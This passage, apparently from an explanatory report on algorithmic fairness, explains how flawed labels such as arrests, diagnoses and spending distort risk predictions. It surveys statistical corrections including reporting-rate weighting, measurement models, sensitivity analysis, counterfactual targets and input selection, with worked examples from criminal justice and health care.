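| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Roughly, since the racial mix is similar in victim surveys |
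| Discriminant validity | Is it free of influences that are not part of the concept? | No, since the arrest rate for the same offence is twice as high in Nashville as in Memphis |
| Consequential validity | What happens if people rely on it? | Courts would underestimate the risk from people in places with few arrests |

The case for using violent arrests as a proxy rests heavily on the third test. But two measures can agree on the racial mix of offenders nationally while one of them is badly wrong about a particular city or offence. This matters because a risk assessment tool scores individuals. These tests can expose a bad proxy, but correcting it requires an estimate of its error.

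### Combining sources with different errors

*Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) combines police records with a victim survey to fill gaps in each. Police records omit unreported crimes. The survey includes many of those crimes but does not follow cases through to an arrest.

They first took 11,145 incidents from a national survey that asks people about crimes against them and whether the police found out. From these they estimated the chance that the police hear about a crime, given its type, the ages, sexes and races of the people involved, any injuries, and so on. They then applied the estimates to about 3.3 million police records from the same 16 states. If the police hear about half of all crimes of a certain kind, each recorded crime of that kind stands for two. In general, a crime with a reporting chance of π counts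 as 1/π crimes, and the arrest rate is:

arrests ÷ (sum of 1/π over all recorded crimes)

Suppose the police record 100 robberies, which are half of the 200 that occur, and make 30 arrests. The arrest rate is 30% for recorded robberies but 15% for all robberies.

| | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes that police hear about | 44% | 48% |
| Arrest rate for crimes that police hear about | 49% | 37% |
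| Arrest rate for all violent crimes | 21% | 17% |

The racial gap in arrest rates shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4. The standard errors in the last row are 7 and 5 points, so the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Among crimes with similar characteristics, the gap was close to zero for sex offences and both kinds of assault, but White robbers had 23% higher odds of arrest than Black robbers.

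This method assumes that reporting rates estimated from the survey also apply to crimes in the police files with the same recorded characteristics. That may be wrong, because the survey data contain little information about location, and people in some neighbourhoods call the police much less than people in others. The method also works badly for crimes that victims seldom report. For sex offences, the estimated reporting rate is about 20%, with a standard error nearly as large, and a more flexible statistical model gave a substantially higher rate.

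Studies disagree even about the direction of some effects of race on arrest. In the 2021 study, Fogliato and colleagues found that White offenders were more likely to be arrested than comparable Black offenders mainly when the victim was White. The 2023 study, which used nearly the same years of police data and adjusted for unreported crime, found the reverse for assaults. A single estimate of these effects is therefore not a sound basis for correcting a label.

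A good estimate of the arrest rate per crime would not be enough to correct a tool's labels, which record whether a person was arrested at all. If someone commits n offences and each has a chance q of leading to an arrest, the chance of at least one arrest is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With one offence, a person whose q is 20% is twice as likely to be arrested as a person whose q is 10%. With five offences each, their chances of arrest are 67% and 41%, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. The correction therefore depends on how often people offend, which cannot be estimated from the police data because they do not track offenders across incidents.

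### Measuring the true outcome for a sample

Sometimes the true outcome can be measured but is too expensive to collect for everyone. A health insurer with only diagnoses on file could send blood tests to a random sample of members who have never had a diabetes diagnosis. The results would show how many cases the diagnosis label misses in each group.

Suppose the insurer tests 500 such members from each of two groups and finds diabetes in 15 from group A and 30 from group B. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 5.6. With 100 tests per group and the same rates, the interval would run from about −2.7 to 8.7 points, and the insurer could not tell whether the label was biased. Checking for bias when the outcome is rare therefore requires a fairly large sample, but still a much smaller one than training a new model on true outcomes would require.

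The sample has to be random, because if doctors choose whom to test, the results describe only the people they already suspected (see the next section). People who don't return the test may also differ from those who do. The test must also work equally well in every group, and even medical devices can fail to do so, as the pulse oximeter does.

No such test exists for crime. Researchers can ask people in confidence what offences they have committed, but the answers are another proxy with its own errors.

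### Latent-variable models

A *latent variable* is a quantity that analysts never observe but infer from several imperfect measures, as psychologists do with intelligence. According to Chew and colleagues, Boeschoten and colleagues (2020) proposed the same approach for fairness, so that analysts can judge an algorithm against the underlying quantity instead of an error-prone proxy.

Suppose an insurer has three measures of patients' need for care: a blood test, the number of emergency visits, and spending. The simplest model describes each measure as:

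measure = a + b × need + error

Here, a is the measure's starting level and b is how strongly it rises with need. If the three errors are unrelated, any tendency of the measures to rise and fall together must come from need. Statisticians express this tendency as a covariance, which for two measures equals the product of their b values when need has a variance of 1. If the covariances are 6 for the first and second measures, 3 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third, the insurer can work out that the b values are 3, 2 and 1 without observing need.

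Comparing groups also requires assuming that a and b are the same in both groups for at least one known measure, an assumption psychologists call *measurement invariance*. Suppose group B has worse average blood test results than group A but the same average spending. The records alone can't show whether group B is sicker. If the blood test works the same way in both groups, group B is sicker and spending understates its need. If spending works the same way in both groups, they are equally sick and the blood test exaggerates group B's need.

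The analyst still has to trust one of the measures, but not the label itself. This helps a lot when one of the measures is a blood test, but much less when they all share a cause of error. For example, people who rarely see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses, fewer prescriptions and lower bills, and because these three measures agree, a latent-variable model will estimate that these people are in good health.

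### A measurement model for undiagnosed diabetes

Mikhaeil and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to bring outside knowledge into the model explicitly. The analyst states a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, and the data then narrow that range. The models are hierarchical, with one layer describing how the true outcome depends on the inputs and another describing how the label arises from the true outcome.

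Their main example is diabetes, with doctors' diagnoses as the label. Let X be a person's inputs, such as age and weight, and β the weights on them. The model is:

severity = Xβ + random variation

has diabetes if severity ≥ 0

has a diagnosis if severity ≥ t + e

The threshold t is how severe the disease must become before a doctor diagnoses it, and is higher for people without health insurance. The small, non-negative random amount e allows for personal differences such as reluctance to see a doctor. The model assumes that no diagnosis is mistaken.

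Diagnoses alone cannot reveal t, so Mikhaeil and colleagues worked it out from published research, in three steps:

1. About 14% of American adults have diabetes. In the model, this means that average severity is about −1.8, which puts 14.2% of people above zero.
2. Among people with diabetes, about 16% of those with insurance and 29% of those without it have no diagnosis.
3. A threshold of 0.21 leaves 11.8% of people with a diagnosis, so doctors miss about 17% of cases. A threshold of 0.38 leaves 10.2%, so they miss about 28%. These are close to the published figures, and become the thresholds for insured and uninsured people.

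If we ignore e, an insured person with an 11.8% chance of having a diagnosis and an uninsured person with a 10.2% chance now get the same estimated risk of diabetes, 14.2%. An ordinary model trained on diagnoses would give the uninsured person the lower score.

The researchers tested the measurement model on a national health survey that included blood tests, which they withheld from the model during training. As in the earlier diabetes experiment, ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and the one that used insurance status as an input was worse for uninsured people. The measurement model was well calibrated for both insured and uninsured people. It classified 86.2% of people correctly, compared with 86.1% for a model trained on the blood tests themselves and 85.8% for the ordinary models, so its main benefit was fairer scores for the uninsured rather than greater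 overall accuracy.

This was a favourable test, because the thresholds came from research on the same country in overlapping years. That research depended on testing people without a diagnosis. A measurement model can apply a small amount of information about the true outcome to a large dataset, but it can't work without that information.

The researchers' other example, a simulation of crime and arrests, illustrates what happens without it. More heavily policed neighbourhoods have more arrests, partly because police catch more people there and perhaps partly because people there offend more. In the model, the total effect of neighbourhood on arrests is:

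direct effect of policing + (effect of neighbourhood on offending × effect of offending on arrests)

The data determine only the total. A total of 0.3 could be 0.3 + (0 × 0.4), with no difference in offending, or 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.4), with a large one. The 20% and 10% arrest rates presented the same problem. The model predicted offending well when the researchers gave it priors centred on the true values, which they knew because they had created the data themselves. When they gave it the wrong effect of neighbourhood on offending, it systematically overestimated or underestimated crime in heavily policed areas. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that prior assumptions about crime always skew predictions of crime from arrests.

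### When people supply the labels

Developers who rely on human ratings often treat the majority view as the truth. That makes sense if the raters are trying to measure the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but not if they are measuring different things.

Chew and colleagues (2026) devised a way to tell these situations apart and tried it on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

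If an error means disagreeing with the majority, the odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for clear ones. This figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the pattern of answers. If an error means an answer that the same person later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs. Lasting differences between the four people explained much of the variation in these rejections, and differences between the sentences explained hardly any. Many answers that a majority vote would count as mistakes were therefore readings that the people who gave them still held two months later.

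The evidence is mixed for Chew and colleagues' conclusion that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared one. In their analysis of who accepted whose answers, differences between sentence pairs had a variance of 0.94, nearly as large as the 1.16 for differences in how strict the reviewers were. The tendency of particular people to agree with each other had a variance of only 0.23. The study also included only four people doing one task.

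The reason raters disagree matters for choosing a target. If they disagree because items are unclear, a developer can improve the label with better instructions. If they disagree because of lasting differences between them, the majority label records the view of whichever kind of rater is most common.

### How much error would overturn a result

If nobody knows the size of the label error, an analyst can use *sensitivity analysis*, which means trying a range of sizes to see when the conclusion changes. Fogliato and colleagues used it in their 2020 study of COMPAS and found that as few as twenty unrecorded reoffenders could overturn a calibration result. Sensitivity analysis can also put bounds on a tool's error rates.

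Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants, and the police later rearrest 400 of them. The tool had flagged 200 of those 400 as high risk, along with 150 of the other 600. Its true positive rate appears to be 50% and its false positive rate 25%. But if 100 of the 600 reoffended without being caught, the real rates depend on how many of those 100 the tool had flagged.

| Uncaught reoffenders flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
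|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 40% | 30% |
| 40 of 100 | 48% | 22% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 100 of 100 | 60% | 10% |

The analyst cannot know which row is right, but can say that the true positive rate is between 40% and 60%.

The same reasoning applies to a dispute about COMPAS. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones. A common reply was that such gaps result from different rearrest rates and would disappear if the groups reoffended equally. White defendants had both a lower true positive rate (52%) and a lower false positive rate (23%) than Black defendants, so both White rates would have to rise for both gaps to shrink. No row of the table has both rates above their starting values of 50% and 25%, which suggests why counting uncaught White reoffenders cannot raise both.

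Fogliato and colleagues then supposed that 12% of White defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would make the White reoffending rate equal to the recorded Black rate. Under most assumptions about the scores of these uncaught reoffenders, the racial disparities became larger. Equal reoffending rates would therefore not show that the tool is fair, and might strengthen the evidence that it is biased.

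Some of the limits are too wide to be useful. When rearrest is the outcome, COMPAS gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 69% of the time in both racial groups. If 5% of White defendants were uncaught reoffenders, the figure for White defendants could be anywhere from 63% to 76%. If 12% were, it could be anywhere from 51%, barely better than guessing, to 84%.

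Whether COMPAS is calibrated for reoffending also depends on the uncaught reoffenders' scores if there are few of them. COMPAS would fail a second calibration test for some patterns of scores if 4% of White defendants were uncaught reoffenders, and at about 7% it would fail whatever their scores were. These figures assume that the Black defendants' records are complete, so they describe how much more reoffending would have to go unrecorded among White defendants than among Black defendants. Such a gap is plausible for drug crime, but the arrest rates of 21% and 17% for violent crime are not evidence of one.

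Fawkes and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into general software. The user describes how the label might be wrong and sets a maximum error, and the program searches for the largest and smallest values a fairness measure could take. The software reproduced the 2020 limits for COMPAS, and the researchers then changed the assumptions. If uncaught reoffenders are as likely to have been flagged as caught ones, the true positive rate equals the recorded one no matter how many reoffenders go uncaught, as in the third row of the table.

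That assumption would remove much of the uncertainty, but it is hard to believe. Someone who offends in a city with few arrests is less likely to be caught and also has fewer past arrests to raise their score. Uncaught reoffenders would then have lower scores than caught ones. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so the analyst can see which assumptions added later affect the result.

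They also ran the program on the 14 benchmark datasets they had examined for flawed labels. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion, as expected, since it does not use the outcome. Criteria that compare how often a prediction turns out to be right in each group were the least robust. In one dataset, with up to 5% of labels wrong and up to 5% of people missing from the data, the gap in equalized odds could reach its largest possible value. These are worst cases, and real errors may do far less damage. But a developer who reports that a model satisfies equalized odds, without evidence about label error, has not ruled them out.

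### When not to use the prediction

An organisation can still use an algorithm with label error if the same people would be selected under every plausible assumption about the error. If the assumptions affect who is selected, but a few hundred blood tests would settle them, the organisation should pay for the tests. The decision is difficult when it depends on an assumption nobody can check.

Suppose a court detains anyone whose predicted chance of arrest is above 15%, and knows only that 20% of group A and 10% of group B are arrested. It will detain everyone in group A and nobody in group B. This is indefensible if the groups offend at the same rate, and the arrest records cannot rule out that they do. Real tools have more information about each defendant, but much of it is past arrests, which have the same flaw. A court should not use such a score to compare the risk of offending between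 people from places or groups with different chances of arrest, especially when deciding who goes to jail.

The same score may suit another purpose. A county that wants to know how many jail beds it will need next year needs to predict arrests themselves, so arrest is the ideal target. Developers can also narrow the target. Fogliato and colleagues suggest predicting one type of crime at a time, which would at least stop differences in arrest rates between offences from distorting the scores. They also consider building a separate tool for each jurisdiction, but most places have too little data.

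Dropping the score does not get rid of the flawed records, because a judge who reads a defendant's list of past arrests relies on them too. An organisation that offers help can sometimes avoid the problem by giving it to everyone or holding a lottery, neither of which requires knowing who is most at risk.

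## What if the outcome depends on the decision itself?

A label can be accurate and still mislead, because what happens to people depends on what others do for them. Doctors deciding whether to admit a patient want to know how the patient would do at home. But hospital records show how past patients did after that decision was made, and the patients in most danger often got the most care.

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) recounts a case from 1995. A team that included Rich Caruana was building models to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The label was whether the patient died. A neural network predicted it well: about 86% of the time, it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. But another model, which learned readable rules from the same data, had learned that asthma lowers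 a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The likely reason, according to doctors, was that they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their death rate.

Suppose that with ordinary care, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma and 10% of other pneumonia patients would die, and that intensive care would lower the rate for those with asthma to 5%. If a hospital puts only the patients with asthma in intensive care, its records will show death rates of 5% for them and 10% for the rest. A model trained on these records will rate the patients with asthma as half as risky as the others, although with ordinary care they would be twice as risky. If the hospital used these scores to decide whom to send home, it would take away the intensive care that had made the scores low.

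### Target specification bias

Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with a treatment and Y(0) for that person's outcome without it. The records can contain only one of these. The other is *counterfactual*, meaning it would have followed from a decision nobody made. In the example, the doctors need Y(0) for everyone, but the label is Y(1) for patients with asthma and Y(0) for the rest.

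Tal calls this kind of mismatch *target specification bias*, a gap between the variable that decision-makers have in mind and the one that even a perfect label records. It is not label bias, because nobody miscounted the deaths. It also differs from using cost in place of illness, because here the label and the ideal target are both deaths from pneumonia. Choosing another column from the database will therefore not fully solve the problem.

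More data from the same hospital won't reveal the problem either, because the new patients with asthma will also have gone to intensive care. Tal argues that a generic fairness check, such as comparing error rates between groups, will miss it for the same reason. To find it, somebody has to know how the hospital treats people with asthma.

Tal suggests dealing with the problem as the science of measurement does. Physicists define the second by the behaviour of an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. They estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and include the uncertainty when they report the clock's accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical algorithms likewise to state which conditions should be equal for all patients and estimate how far real care departs from them.

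Tal describes the target in the pneumonia case as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. But a patient's risk may be very different in intensive care than at home, so, as Tal acknowledges, doctors may need a separate prediction for each option.

The right counterfactual to predict depends on the decision. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues distinguish decisions to offer help from decisions to grant an opportunity. A county that screens reports of child abuse wants to know the risk to a child if it does not step in, which is Y(0). A lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay if it made the loan, which is Y(1). The paper also cites a finding that ordinary models underestimate the risk of high-risk people who would respond best to help. This happens because effective help makes the people who received it look safer in the records.

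Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a model trained on such records can also go out of date when practice changes. If a court introduces services that help defendants stay out of trouble before trial, a model trained on older cases will overestimate their risk.

### Patients nobody has tested

Sometimes the decision determines whether a label exists. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases the defendant, and a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call these *selective labels*.

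A partner of Obermeyer and colleagues faced this problem when it wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with diabetes. A common approach is to train an algorithm on all patients to predict who will have high blood sugar. This counts every patient who has never had a blood-sugar test as healthy, because they have no high result on file.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have high blood sugar. Doctors test 80% of group A and 40% of group B, choosing patients at random. The records will show 80 high results in group A and 40 in group B, so an algorithm trained on everyone will learn a risk of 8% for A and 4% for B. Among only the tested patients, the rate is 10% in both groups (80 out of 800 and 40 out of 400).

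The partner therefore trained its algorithm only on tested patients and used it to score the untested ones as well. It planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest scores. In early results, the patients the algorithm identified were disproportionately people of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of them had high blood sugar.

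The remedy assumes that untested patients have the same chance of high blood sugar as tested patients with similar records. Random testing guarantees this in the example, but real doctors choose whom to test. If they test people who complain of thirst, and the complaint is not entered in the database, the tested patients will be sicker than untested patients whose records look the same, and the algorithm will overestimate the risk of the untested. But people who cannot get to a doctor may have had uncontrolled diabetes for years, in which case the algorithm will underestimate their risk. The remedy also requires doctors to test some patients of every kind, because the algorithm cannot learn the risk of a kind of patient they never test.

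The kits check part of this assumption. If most results come back normal, the algorithm has overestimated the risk. But kits sent only to high scorers cannot reveal people with high blood sugar and low scores. To find them, the partner would also have to send kits to a random sample of the remaining untested patients.

Michigan Medicine's *Racial differences in medical testing could introduce bias to AI models* warns that a model trained only on tested patients might be inaccurate for people who are less ill. The researchers it describes kept the untested patients and wrote an algorithm to estimate which of them were probably ill from their race and vital signs, such as blood pressure. They tested it on simulated data in which they had relabelled ill patients as untested and healthy. This test can show whether the method corrects the errors they introduced, but not whether hospitals' errors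 follow the same pattern.

This case is easy because blood tests are cheap and almost harmless. A lender could collect the missing labels by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on some of them. To do the same, a court would have to release defendants it considers dangerous.

### Correcting for label error, treatment and selection together

Label error, treatment effects and selection can all affect the same records. Guerdan and colleagues describe a patient whom a hospital leaves out of a care programme and who then has an undiagnosed heart attack, so the label wrongly shows no heart attack. In the programme, the same patient would have avoided the heart attack but been misdiagnosed with one, so the label would have been wrong in the opposite direction.

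Their *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* proposes a way to correct for all three problems. Suppose the aim is to predict who would be ill without the programme. Among people outside it, let α be the share of healthy people whom the records wrongly show as ill, and β the share of ill people whom the records miss. Then for any kind of person:

recorded risk = (1 − β) × true risk + α × (1 − true risk)

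If α is 10% and β is 30%, a true risk of 50% appears in the records as 40%. The method works backwards from the recorded risk in three steps, using a different part of the data for each:

1. Estimate α and β. The analyst fits an ordinary model to the recorded outcomes of people outside the programme and adds two pieces of outside knowledge, called *anchors*. If some people are known to have no risk at all, any risk the model gives them must come from false records, so the lowest predicted risk, say 10%, is α. If research puts the true average risk at 30% and the recorded average is 28%, the equation then gives a β of 30%.
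2. Estimate each person's chance of staying outside the programme, given their inputs.
3. Train the final model on people outside the programme. Those whose chance of staying outside was small get more weight, because they stand in for similar people who joined. The analyst also changes the penalty for a wrong prediction to allow for label error.

For a person whom the records show as ill, the new penalty is:

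[(1 − α) × penalty if ill − β × penalty if healthy] ÷ (1 − α − β)

The formula for people recorded as healthy swaps α with β and "ill" with "healthy". Averaged over many people, these penalties equal those the true labels would have given.

The method needs four assumptions. The error rates α and β must be the same for everyone who received the same decision. Each record must show the outcome of the decision the person received. No unrecorded factor can have influenced both the decision and the outcome. Every kind of person must have had some chance of receiving either decision.

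The assumption about error rates is a serious limitation when the concern is bias between groups, because label bias is often a difference in those rates. Guerdan and colleagues accept that the assumption can be unreasonable, including for the care-management programme in the 2019 study. They suggest combining their method with others that give each group its own error rates, which would require anchors for every group.

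They first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew what would have happened to everyone without treatment. The table shows how often each model predicted this correctly after training on 60,000 cases, averaged over five combinations of error rates.

| What the model corrects for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Label error only | 61% |
| Treatment only | 65% |
| All three problems, with estimated error rates | 67% |
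| All three problems, with the true error rates | 74% |
| Nothing to correct (trained on true outcomes without treatment) | 77% |

The model in the second row had perfect labels for what actually happened, so better record-keeping could not have raised its 61%. Correcting for all three problems helped a lot when the researchers supplied the true error rates. When the method had to estimate them, it did little better than correcting for treatment alone. It did worse when false positives and false negatives were equally common, because such errors pull every risk towards 50% without moving any across it.

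Guerdan and colleagues then tested the method on data from two randomised trials, one of a job retraining programme and one of a 2008 lottery for public health insurance in Oregon. They deliberately changed some of the recorded outcomes. With the true error rates, the method estimated the programmes' average effects about as well as a model trained on the unchanged outcomes. With estimated error rates, the results depended heavily on the anchors, which are the assumptions about risk used to estimate those rates. Estimates that assumed somebody was certain to have the outcome were poor, because nobody in the Oregon data had an estimated risk above about 85%. The method did well when it used the true average risk and the assumption that somebody had no risk. In practice an analyst could not check the anchors this way, because the true outcomes would be unknown. Like the measurement models in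 the previous section, the method depends on accurate outside knowledge.

### Need and benefit

A perfect forecast of what would happen without help still does not show how much the help would change. For a bad outcome, such as a hospital stay, the two possible targets for people with inputs X are:

need = E[Y(0) | X]

benefit = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

Suppose a support programme can choose among three kinds of patients.

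| Patients | Risk of a hospital stay without help | Risk with help | Stays prevented per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced heart failure | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| Poorly controlled diabetes | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| Mild asthma | 10% | 8% | 2 |

If the programme ranks patients by need, it will give its first 100 places to people with heart failure and prevent 5 hospital stays. Giving those places to the people with diabetes would prevent 25. Ranking by need and ranking by benefit would give the same order if the help halved everyone's risk, since people at higher risk would then have more to gain. To prevent as many stays as possible, a programme should rank people by risk only if the help does more for those at higher risk.

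### When people need different kinds of help

Forecasts are even less useful when people with the same risk need different kinds of help. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) consider a college that wants more first-year students to return for a second year. Some students leave because they lack the mathematics their courses require, and would stay if they had tutoring. Others leave because they work long hours to pay their bills, and they need financial aid.

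Suppose the college has 1,600 first-year students. Of these, 300 lack only the mathematics, 300 lack only the time, 100 lack both, and 900 have neither problem. Any student with a problem will leave unless the college fixes it, and the college can afford only one kind of help per student. Keeping a student is worth twice the cost of tutoring one. The table compares three things the college might know before it offers tutoring.

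| What the college knows | Wrong predictions of who leaves | Students tutored | Students kept | Net gain, in tutoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will leave | 0 | 700 | 300 | −100 |
| Who lacks the mathematics | 300 | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Who lacks only the mathematics | 400 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The perfect forecast is the least useful of the three. If the college tutored everyone the forecast identified, it would spend more than it gained, because 400 of the 700 would leave even with tutoring. A mathematics test predicts departures less accurately but is better for deciding whom to tutor.

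Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If no one kind of help would work for everyone who would otherwise fail, some other single measurement is a better guide to action than knowing the outcome in advance. They construct such a measurement by marking the people who would fail without a particular kind of help but succeed with it, which amounts to measuring benefit. They assume that every state is either good or bad, and that the planner knows how the states produce the outcome and can measure any combination of them. A real college may not be able to obtain the better measurement.

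Two education programmes mentioned in the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues had results in line with this theory. Wisconsin's dropout warning system predicts which pupils are at risk, and an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The programmes served different students in different ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

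### Whether people at higher risk benefit more

The evidence on the link between risk and benefit is mixed. The 2025 paper discusses an American scheme that scores unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they are likely to claim benefits, and requires high scorers to attend employment services and training. A 2003 study improved the predictions but found that they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Better predictions would therefore not have sent the services to the people who gained most from them.

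The paper also examines Cook County, Illinois, which for a time used risk scores to recommend which defendants should be under electronic monitoring before trial. Monitoring reduced missed court dates slightly more among higher-risk defendants, but its average effect was also larger for non-Hispanic White defendants than for Black or White Hispanic defendants. Using a single risk threshold therefore meant recommending monitoring for some people on whom it had little effect, and monitoring restricts a person's freedom whether or not it works. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and unable to settle what the policy should be.

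The broadest test is *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024), which used five datasets from different fields. In most of them, people at higher risk tended to benefit more, so choosing by risk should usually be better than choosing at random. Choosing by estimated benefit was clearly better than choosing by risk in only one dataset, STAR, from a Tennessee experiment on class sizes. Even there, the advantage shrank and eventually vanished as the researchers increased the confounding, which is the influence of unrecorded factors on both who gets help and how they fare.

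Need can be a better target than benefit in practice, even if benefit is preferable in theory. An analyst can estimate need from people who received no help, but estimating benefit requires data on comparable people with and without help, preferably from a randomised trial. Without such data, ranking people by estimated benefit may be less reliable than ranking them by risk.

Some organisations also have moral reasons to put the worst-off first, even if the same help would achieve more for others. According to the 2025 paper, this is a legitimate choice, but organisations should make it openly instead of presenting it as efficiency. Ranking by benefit can also penalise people for a programme's faults. If a clinic's support does little for patients who can't get there, an algorithm that predicts benefit will give them low scores, although the clinic could have helped them more by arranging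 transport.

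## Which inputs should a model use when its target is flawed?

An organisation that cannot replace a flawed label can still choose the model's inputs. Adding an input generally improves predictions of the label, but if the label is flawed, it can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can happen with the common "kitchen sink" approach, in which developers give a model every available input and expect the useless ones to have little effect. They propose dropping an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

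### Two people with the same arrest record

In the main example, a court wants to know who will offend, but its model is trained on arrests. Suppose two people were each arrested once last year, one living in a heavily policed area and the other in a less heavily policed one. Each area has 1,280 offenders. Half of them commit one offence a year and half commit three, and these rates don't change. The only difference between the areas is that an offence leads to an arrest half the time in the heavily policed area and a quarter of the time in the other.

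| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| People with one arrest who commit one offence a year | 320 | 160 |
| People with one arrest who commit three offences a year | 240 | 270 |
| Average offences next year, among people with one arrest | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Average arrests next year, among people with one arrest | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The person in the heavily policed area has probably offended less. Half of the people there who offend three times have two or three arrests, compared with 16% in the lightly policed area, so someone there with only one arrest is more likely to be an occasional offender. But the police will catch a larger share of that person's offences next year. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict 0.9 arrests for this person and 0.6 for the other. If the court treats these figures as the risk of offending, it will wrongly rank the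 person in the heavily policed area as the higher risk.

Without neighbourhood, the model predicts about 0.8 arrests for both. This still misses the difference in offending, but it doesn't reverse it.

### The theorem

As before, let Y be the label and Y* the true outcome. Let X be the inputs that the model will use in any case, and Z the input that the developer might drop. The full model predicts F = E[Y | X, Z] and the short model predicts S = E[Y | X], which are the best possible predictions of the label from each set of inputs. The theorem compares their average squared errors on the true outcome:

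E[(F − Y*)²] − E[(S − Y*)²] = (E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)]) − 2 × E[Cov(F, Y* | X)]

Var is the variance, which measures how far a quantity spreads around its average, and Cov is the covariance. If the result is positive, the full model is worse.

The part in large brackets is how much Z improves predictions of the label. It is never negative, and here it counts against the full model. An informative input spreads out the predictions for people with the same X, and this extra spread only adds error unless the predictions rise with the true outcome. The last term measures how well they do. If, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions from the full model tend to have lower true outcomes, or if the two are unrelated, the short model is better.

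For a single input that the full model multiplies by a fixed weight, this leads to the criterion about opposite correlations. It also covers an input that is uncorrelated with the true outcome once the other inputs are known.

Opposite correlations are enough to justify dropping an input, but they aren't necessary. With a fixed weight, the equation implies that Z helps only if its relationship with the true outcome is more than half as strong as its relationship with the label. For example, if one more unit of Z goes with 10 more points on the label among people with the same X, the model without Z is better when that unit goes with 4 more points on the true outcome, and the model with Z is better when it goes with 6. When the label's only error is random noise unrelated to the inputs, the two relationships are equally strong, so the usual advice to include more inputs holds, as Zanger-Tishler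 and colleagues find.

They also built a simple model of arrests, in which policing and offending each have an effect of 0.4 on arrests, measured in standard deviations. When neighbourhood has no effect on offending, its covariance with future offending among people with the same arrest record is −0.064, while its covariance with future arrests is about 0.31. According to their formulas, the two covariances have opposite signs until the effect of neighbourhood on offending reaches about 0.09. But the short model, which omits neighbourhood, remains better until that effect reaches about 0.38, nearly as large as the effect of policing on arrests. Between those two values, a developer who relied only on the signs would keep neighbourhood when dropping it would be better.

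### Felony cases with simulated offending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then trained two models to predict rearrest, using records of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The short model used age and the number of past arrests, and the full model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district.

The records did not show who had really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it. In their formula, ρ sets how much more or less likely people are to offend if they were arrested in a heavily policed district, compared with others of the same age and record. For example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if arrested outside these districts. The same person arrested inside one has a 21% chance if ρ is −1 and a 67% chance if ρ is 1.

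The short model was better at telling simulated offenders from non-offenders when ρ was negative, and the full model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Nobody can determine ρ from the county's records, so the study does not show whether a real court should use neighbourhood. The researchers also gave age and past arrests roughly the same weights for offending as they have for rearrest. The simulation therefore tests only the neighbourhood input and assumes the other two are sound.

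### The correlation that has to be assumed

A developer can use the records to calculate how an input correlates with the label, but usually has to assume how it correlates with the true outcome, because the records don't include that outcome.

Police may patrol an area heavily because it has more crime, which could reverse the conclusion of the example of the two people. If three-quarters of the offenders there, instead of half, committed three offences a year, those with one arrest would commit an average of 2.4 offences next year. This is slightly more than the 2.3 in the lightly policed area, so a model that uses neighbourhood as an input would rank the two people correctly, although it would greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

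Developers can also easily misjudge an input because the correlation that matters is the one among people who are alike on the other inputs. In the original example, the two areas have the same mix of offenders, so neighbourhood has no correlation with offending overall. But among people with the same number of arrests the correlation is negative, so neighbourhood can still do harm as an input.

The best solution is to measure the true outcome for a sample of people, as with the blood tests described earlier, and see which model predicts it better. If this is impossible, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of assumptions, as they did with ρ, or reasoning about how the records came to exist. They advise particular caution with inputs that have no direct bearing on the risk, because these often do little to improve predictions of the true outcome.

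### Finding high-need patients with fewer inputs

The researchers' second case study had a measure of the true outcome. They used the synthetic records released with the 2019 health-care study, which were designed to resemble the hospital's real ones. Both models predicted future medical costs. The full model had 150 inputs, covering patients' current health, past spending and demographic details. The short model had only the 128 inputs on current health.

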